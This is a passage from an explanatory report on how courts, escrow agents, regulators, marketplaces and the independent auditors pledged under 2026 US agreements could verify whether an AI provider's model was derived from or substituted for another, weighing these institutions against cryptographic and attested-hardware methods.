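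Those false-alarm rates assume that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose instead, as before, that one innocent model in ten matches 10% of the time and the others never do. One test then raises a false alarm in one case in 31, and the majority of three tests does so in one case in 41, so the extra tests help little. The second tester should therefore use a different kind of fingerprint, or at least calibrate its threshold on different models.

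### Courts and their experts

A court, unlike an escrow agent or auditor, can order an unwilling company to produce its weights. In the United States, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one party to a lawsuit inspect, copy and test electronic information that the other controls. If a company disobeys an order to produce its weights, Rule 37 allows the judge to treat the disputed facts as proven or to enter judgment against the company.

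The developer first needs enough evidence to bring a plausible lawsuit. A query-only check can provide this evidence, even if its error rate is too high to settle the dispute.

Courts can already protect trade secrets with protective orders under Rule 26(c). Under the model protective order that the federal court in Northern California offers for highly sensitive cases, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer without internet access and may not copy it to any device.

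This arrangement suits weights less well, because reading them is pointless and running them takes special hardware. A model with 400 billion weights occupies 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the secured computer would have to be a small cluster with more than ten 80-gigabyte H100 processors. HuRef's fingerprint is easier to compute in such a room, because it needs only the token table and two layers.

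A judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must consent to the appointment, and in a civil case the parties usually share the cost as the judge directs. The expert reports findings to both parties and can be questioned by both, which makes the expert more accountable than a private escrow agent whose verdict would bind them. American judges also consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so they may exclude a fingerprint if its false positive rate on unrelated models hasn't been measured well.

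The rival could still submit a clean model and serve the copy. A court can't detect this by calculation, but it can question engineers under oath, demand deployment records, and punish anyone who destroys evidence. English courts can also issue a search order, which lets the claimant's representatives enter premises without warning to preserve evidence. The representatives might then copy the weights from the machines that serve customers, if those machines are within the court's jurisdiction.

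A court has little direct power over a company whose staff and servers are abroad, though it may be able to block the company's sales at home. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and few customers would sue over a suspected model substitution that cost them fifty dollars.

### Escrow agents, governments and marketplaces

Software escrow is an established business in which a supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. These agents know how to store valuable files, and many also check that a deposit is complete and that the code compiles. For model fingerprinting, they would have to run a test and never release the file. An agent gets its powers from its contract, so it has none over a rival that never signed one.

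Government institutes have more technical expertise, but many depend on companies' cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute began as a research body without statutory powers. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of certain frontier models before release. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) describes this review as voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting with AI companies in August produced another voluntary framework. If the rules of a test are private, an accused company can't check whether the tester applied the same rules to its competitors.

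Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can compel a provider to give access to a general-purpose model and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The article mentions access through interfaces, source code and other technical means, but doesn't name weights. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission can use this power only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, so a developer couldn't invoke it to settle a private dispute.

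Marketplaces and cloud companies can put commercial pressure on providers by refusing to serve those that won't submit to a check, but some of them also sell models of their own. Xu and Sheng suggest that marketplaces keep a registry of fingerprints for approved base models and their licensed derivatives. Ansari cites an argument by Heim and colleagues that cloud companies could keep records, verify claims and enforce rules for governments.

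| Candidate | What it can do if the provider refuses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US federal court | Order production of the weights and rule against a party that disobeys | Needs a lawsuit and jurisdiction |
| Court-appointed expert | Nothing alone; relies on the judge's orders | Must consent to serve |
| Software escrow agent | Enforce its contract | Reaches only companies that signed |
| European Commission | Demand access to the model and impose fines | Only for purposes of the AI Act |
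| US pre-release review | Nothing | Companies take part voluntarily |
| Marketplace or cloud company | Remove the model or end the service | Reaches only its own customers |
| Commercial auditor | Decline to certify the company | The company chooses and usually pays it |

### The auditors of December 2026

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page safety agreement with President Trump on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to use an independent auditor or evaluator, along with internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, and oversight by a committee of its board. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

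The auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Those controls concern a model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. None of the four commitments covers model identity, either whether one model was derived from another or whether one was substituted for another, and none gives the auditor a right to examine weights.

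On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The contract between an auditor and a company will therefore determine what the auditor may examine.

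A company has good reason to add model identity to that contract, because an audit of a model's safeguards protects customers only if the company serves the model that the auditor tested. An auditor with access to the weights could also certify that a company computed its fingerprint from its real model, which secret comparison alone can't establish. But the developer's auditor would have access only to the developer's systems, so it couldn't inspect the rival's.

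The accord also does not define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it specifies neither the auditor's qualifications nor how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. An auditor that agreed to a narrow scope could issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement.

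More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) call for stricter conditions than the accord's. They ask that evaluators have no AI company as an owner, do no other significant business with AI companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would suit an identity tester too, but in a dispute between two companies, the tester must also be independent of the accuser.

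Anthropic's recent arrangements show how much access a company can agree to give an auditor. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture to test models and their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although the company says that pooled or government funding would be better.

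METR's first results under this kind of access also show that the public may not see an auditor's most informative evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An identity auditor should insist on at least the same right, because otherwise the accused company could decide which parts of the comparison the public learns about.

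### Institutions and protocols

An institution is simpler to set up than a cryptographic system, and a court can compel a company that would never volunteer a proof. An institution can also deal with surprises. If the company claims that a fire destroyed its training records, a judge can ask for the insurance claim, but a cryptographic protocol can only stop when the records are missing. Technical safeguards also tend to assume cooperation. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing models in use and found that 15 have commercial foundations today, but this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates.

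The argument for hardware and cryptography is that an institution accumulates secrets. An auditor that stored fifty companies' model weights would be a target for anyone who wanted the weights of even one. Under a protective order, a judge can punish whoever leaks a file but can't retrieve the copies. An American company and a Chinese one may also find no institution in either country that both accept. They could both check the same zero-knowledge proof, however, if they had agreed on the method and on who keeps the dated list of commitments.

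A court could use both a neutral expert and attested hardware. The judge would order the rival to produce its weights and the deployment records for its service. The expert would choose the prompts and the cut-off, and the comparison would run in attested hardware at a data centre that neither company controls. The expert would see the result of the comparison and the records but not the weights. If the rival refused to take part, the judge could treat the refusal as evidence against it.
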